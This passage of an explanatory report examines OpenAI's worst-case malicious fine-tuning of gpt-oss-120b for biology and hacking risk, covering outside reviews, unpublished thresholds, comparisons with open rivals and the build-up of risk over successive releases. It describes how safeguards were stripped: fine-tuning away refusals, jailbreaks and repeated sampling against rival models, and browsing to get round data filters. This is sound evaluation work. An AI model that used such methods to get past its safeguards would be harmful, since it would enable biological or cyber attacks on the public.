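*Deep Ignorance* (2025), another study from the same month, found that filtering can work well. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but kept their other abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them that knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

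The two results can both be right. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, halving the dataset still leaves about fifty, which may be enough for a large model to learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the material altogether. Their comparison was also cleaner, because their models differed only in the filtering, while gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini may differ in many ways. OpenAI's comparison may not have tested its filter for hazardous material at all, because the company built that filter for GPT-4o and may have also used it on o4-mini's data.

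OpenAI's encouraging result therefore applies to the biology data it halved, but not necessarily to the hazardous documents it filtered out. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that even their thoroughly filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker who gives gpt-oss a browser, as OpenAI did, can therefore get around part of any filter.

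### The verdict and its limits

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training system. OpenAI's researchers left that decision to the group and listed several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they had.

The experiments used a fairly small set of training data, which had gaps. The hacking data, for instance, contained many cryptography puzzles but no real-world examples of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The tools were also simple. OpenAI did not try dividing a task among several copies of a model, which has given other researchers better results. It also did no further pre-training, such as on the hazardous documents it had filtered out. This is probably the most important omission, because although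 an attacker would first have to find such documents, the assumed attacker has a large budget and can collect specialist data.

These gaps make it hard to treat the results as an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In the card, OpenAI said it designed the biology tests to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warned that the hacking scores were probably lower bounds because better tools and methods could raise them. Better tools and methods could raise the biology scores too. The experiments are good evidence that a strong team could not easily push gpt-oss-120b past o3 with the methods of mid-2025, but they do not rule out that someone could.

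Most of the biology tests were also harmless proxies that measured skills a threat would require without asking about the threat itself. The model worked alone in every test, and OpenAI did not report any trial in which novices used the tuned model. A low troubleshooting score makes real help to novices less likely, while the high score on the long-form threat questions makes it more likely, and OpenAI had to weigh the two by judgement. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* nevertheless draws a conclusion about harm from test scores in the abstract of its version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where it says that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited".

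## Outside reviews and the comparison with other open models

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to criticise its fine-tuning method. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on risks from new biotechnologies, and Kang is a computer scientist who has tested how well AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. The draft reported results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b afterwards, so the reviewers were mostly judging planned experiments.

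### The review of the method

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations for drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help would hardly fit into that time. METR offered no view on whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumes, or a case where a biology start-up retrains the model for legitimate reasons, publishes the result and someone else misuses it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval.

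The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One result was TroubleshootingBench, the test built from unpublished laboratory protocols.

One urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test may have been the less cautious choice, because if a model has to pass ProtocolQA to count as High, High is harder to reach. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests then in use, all except ProtocolQA. The refusal probably didn't decide the verdict on gpt-oss-120b, which also fell short on TroubleshootingBench.

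METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six. METR's text gives OpenAI's count of nine adopted out of the full 17, but its table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for High. METR classed it as only partly addressed, but OpenAI listed it in the card as implemented.

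Observers mostly approved of the process. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collected early reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited OpenAI for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it had rejected. He also pointed out that the company had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, then dropped the promise. David Manheim, who opposes publishing the weights of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar".

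### The unpublished thresholds

METR asked which results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High, and why. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test scores, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the point again after the paper was out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

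Pre-registration means fixing a criterion before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it to suit them. It reassures outsiders only if they can check what the criterion was and when the company set it. OpenAI's two answers are compatible, because its Framework treats test scores as only part of the evidence for a judgement. But outsiders can't tell from these answers whether gpt-oss-120b missed the thresholds widely, missed them narrowly, or passed some of them and was still judged to fall short.

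The nondisclosure agreement especially affected this part of METR's account. METR originally discussed differences between the early draft and the published paper when it described OpenAI's response on the criteria. OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because the company considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers can't see what the differences were.

As a workable compromise, METR suggested that OpenAI could regularly update concrete thresholds and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. According to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank CFG, the problem extends beyond OpenAI because developers alone decide whether to publish weights and have no shared standards to guide them.

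Outsiders who looked at the same charts disagreed considerably about the danger. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put the chance that the model would in retrospect count as High at about 25%, and at about 35% for o3. He was reasonably happy with the tests but did not believe they ruled High out. His o3 estimate matters as much as his gpt-oss estimate because OpenAI's main argument was that the tuned gpt-oss model stayed below o3.

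One person who replied to Greenblatt put the risk at next to zero, because the model did worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones and invented facts too often to be useful. Another, with laboratory experience, thought no existing test could settle the question. Growing a pathogen takes manual skills that are hard to write down and harder to measure, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample.

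### How gpt-oss compared with its open rivals

SecureBio also tested gpt-oss-120b directly. Its four automated tests covered work with selected pathogens, basic molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few biologists have. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the tuned versions averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing and performed similarly to o3. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and probed it by hand. OpenAI reports in the card that, across all this work, the tuned model generally beat R1-0528 but was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

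At the time, R1-0528 was the most capable open model available for comparison. On SecureBio's evidence alone, gpt-oss-120b would have become the leading open model in biology by a small margin. While OpenAI was still testing, two more Chinese models came out, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. SecureBio had already finished, so OpenAI did its own comparison with gpt-oss. It concluded that both were competitive with the tuned model and that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The third premise therefore depends heavily on two models that were only weeks old and on OpenAI's own comparisons.

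In OpenAI's biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss-120b was generally the strongest open model, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form threat questions, the differences between it and all three rivals were within the margin of error. OpenAI also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the released versions of the rivals. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

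The comparison mostly favored the tuned gpt-oss model because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models. It did use jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past their refusals on the long-form questions. But an attacker could also fine-tune a rival such as Kimi K2, so the scores understate what the rivals can do and overstate gpt-oss's lead.

Browsing biases the result in the same direction, because gpt-oss could look things up while its rivals had to answer from memory, with two partial exceptions. SecureBio gave R1-0528 a browser, though OpenAI warned that the browsing software introduced some uncertainty. OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing could help an open model.

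Both biases strengthen OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk. If an untuned rival without a browser matches the tuned gpt-oss, gpt-oss probably adds little risk. The comparison is less reassuring about absolute risk, because a tuned Kimi K2 might be more dangerous than any open model OpenAI measured.

However, gpt-oss-120b is faster and cheaper to run than Kimi K2 or the Qwen model OpenAI tested, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and the Qwen model probably has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for each token. gpt-oss-120b has about half as many as the Qwen model and activates only 5.1 billion. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the greater speed and lower cost would matter to someone planning an attack. Size might matter more for fine-tuning, since a smaller model needs less hardware. OpenAI acknowledged in the paper that how easy a model is to fine-tune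 and run could affect marginal risk, but it compared only test scores.

TroubleshootingBench was the exception. Both the tuned gpt-oss-120b and the original beat the rivals on it by a statistically significant margin. This is awkward for OpenAI, because it built this test to give better evidence of hands-on skill than ProtocolQA. Tuning explains little of the lead, since the original model had it too. All the models still scored well below the 80th-percentile expert, but "does not significantly advance the frontier" fits the other three tests better than this one.

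### Many small steps

Even with good measurement, a marginal test can let risk build up over successive releases, because each new model can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and its release then raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI conceded in the paper that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any single large jump.

TroubleshootingBench scores show how quickly this could happen. The tuned gpt-oss-120b scored 25.7%, and OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4%. The baseline never falls, because nobody can withdraw published weights. If each later open model beat the previous best by three points, roughly the low end of the gap SecureBio measured between R1-0528 and the tuned gpt-oss, the fourth would pass the threshold without any of them making a large jump.

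OpenAI responds by also applying an absolute limit. A company that refuses to release any High model will stop at that level, however small the last step towards it. Mowshowitz thought this combination was the right rule for a company determined to publish weights, provided that a bad result would have stopped the release. But the limit binds only the company that adopts it. If a competitor publishes a High model first, the marginal argument will support releasing others like it. The limit also depends on correctly measuring whether a model is High, which brings back the dispute over thresholds.

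Mowshowitz doubted that the step was as small as OpenAI claimed, and described one of the card's comparisons as "a potentially substantial jump". He also saw that the process could repeat, with each company releasing a model that was better than the existing ones, but not by enough to count as a large step. He granted that OpenAI's small addition mattered little if other developers would publish their models regardless.

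Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biology, but he thought the absolute risk from models this capable mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. This figure is an average over many possible futures, most of them with no attack. For example, a 0.02% chance of an attack that killed ten million people would produce it. Greenblatt did not derive the number from data, and it could be far off.

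He still tentatively supported the release, because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the longer term. He thought safety researchers, including those at Redwood, would do better work with the weights. His position shows that a small marginal risk can still mean a large expected harm, and that a person can accept both and favour publication. It also makes the case for release depend on the benefits in OpenAI's first premise, because if the research benefits turn out to be small, his estimate becomes an argument against the release.

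Mowshowitz's main objection was to distillation, a risk that OpenAI did not mention in the card. Other companies can train their own models on gpt-oss's output, which is more valuable because it includes unfiltered reasoning text. He expected Chinese developers to learn OpenAI's methods this way and catch up faster, so he called the release a "huge mistake" even leaving aside direct misuse. OpenAI's tests could not have detected this effect because they measured only what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself.

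### Open models since gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI considered all existing frontier models solidly below High in cybersecurity. It deployed the first model it treated as High in that category in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical by September. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

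These are hosted models, which OpenAI can monitor and restrict. Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI both estimate that open models are about four months behind hosted ones. If the same gap held for hacking, open models would have matched OpenAI's first High model around June 2026 and would match Astra around January 2027. These dates are only rough estimates, since general ability and hacking skill may not advance together.

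A test by the nonprofit SaferAI suggests that the gap is short in hacking and biology. It found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, so an attacker would not need to remove its refusals, which was the first step of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. CFG counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss from which other people have already removed the refusals.

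OpenAI anticipated this trend in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warning that even small open models might reach High if AI kept advancing at a similar pace. Releasing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. OpenAI also called for more investment in technologies that make society more resilient to biological and digital attacks.

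### Later use of malicious fine-tuning

OpenAI did not repeat the experiments for its next open-weight models, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models released in October 2025. These are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that label content according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company considered the earlier worst-case results to still apply because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable, since an attacker already had gpt-oss and would gain little from a version trained to classify text. But any mistake in the original experiments would also affect this conclusion.

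Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did run a study of this kind before publishing the weights of its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal tests, tests by four independent organisations, and fine-tuning intended to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company called it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It therefore also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability, or ability to handle more than text would make harmful capabilities easier to use. OpenAI had named ease of use as a possible factor but had not tested it.

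The practice may be becoming standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights directly, merging it with another model or steering its internal activity while it runs. OpenAI tested less broadly, relying mainly on reinforcement learning and briefly trying a few other methods in its hacking tests.

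The fine-tuning and the longer list of attacks do not solve the problem of small steps. Thinking Machines still based its decision mainly on whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and those models become more capable with every release.
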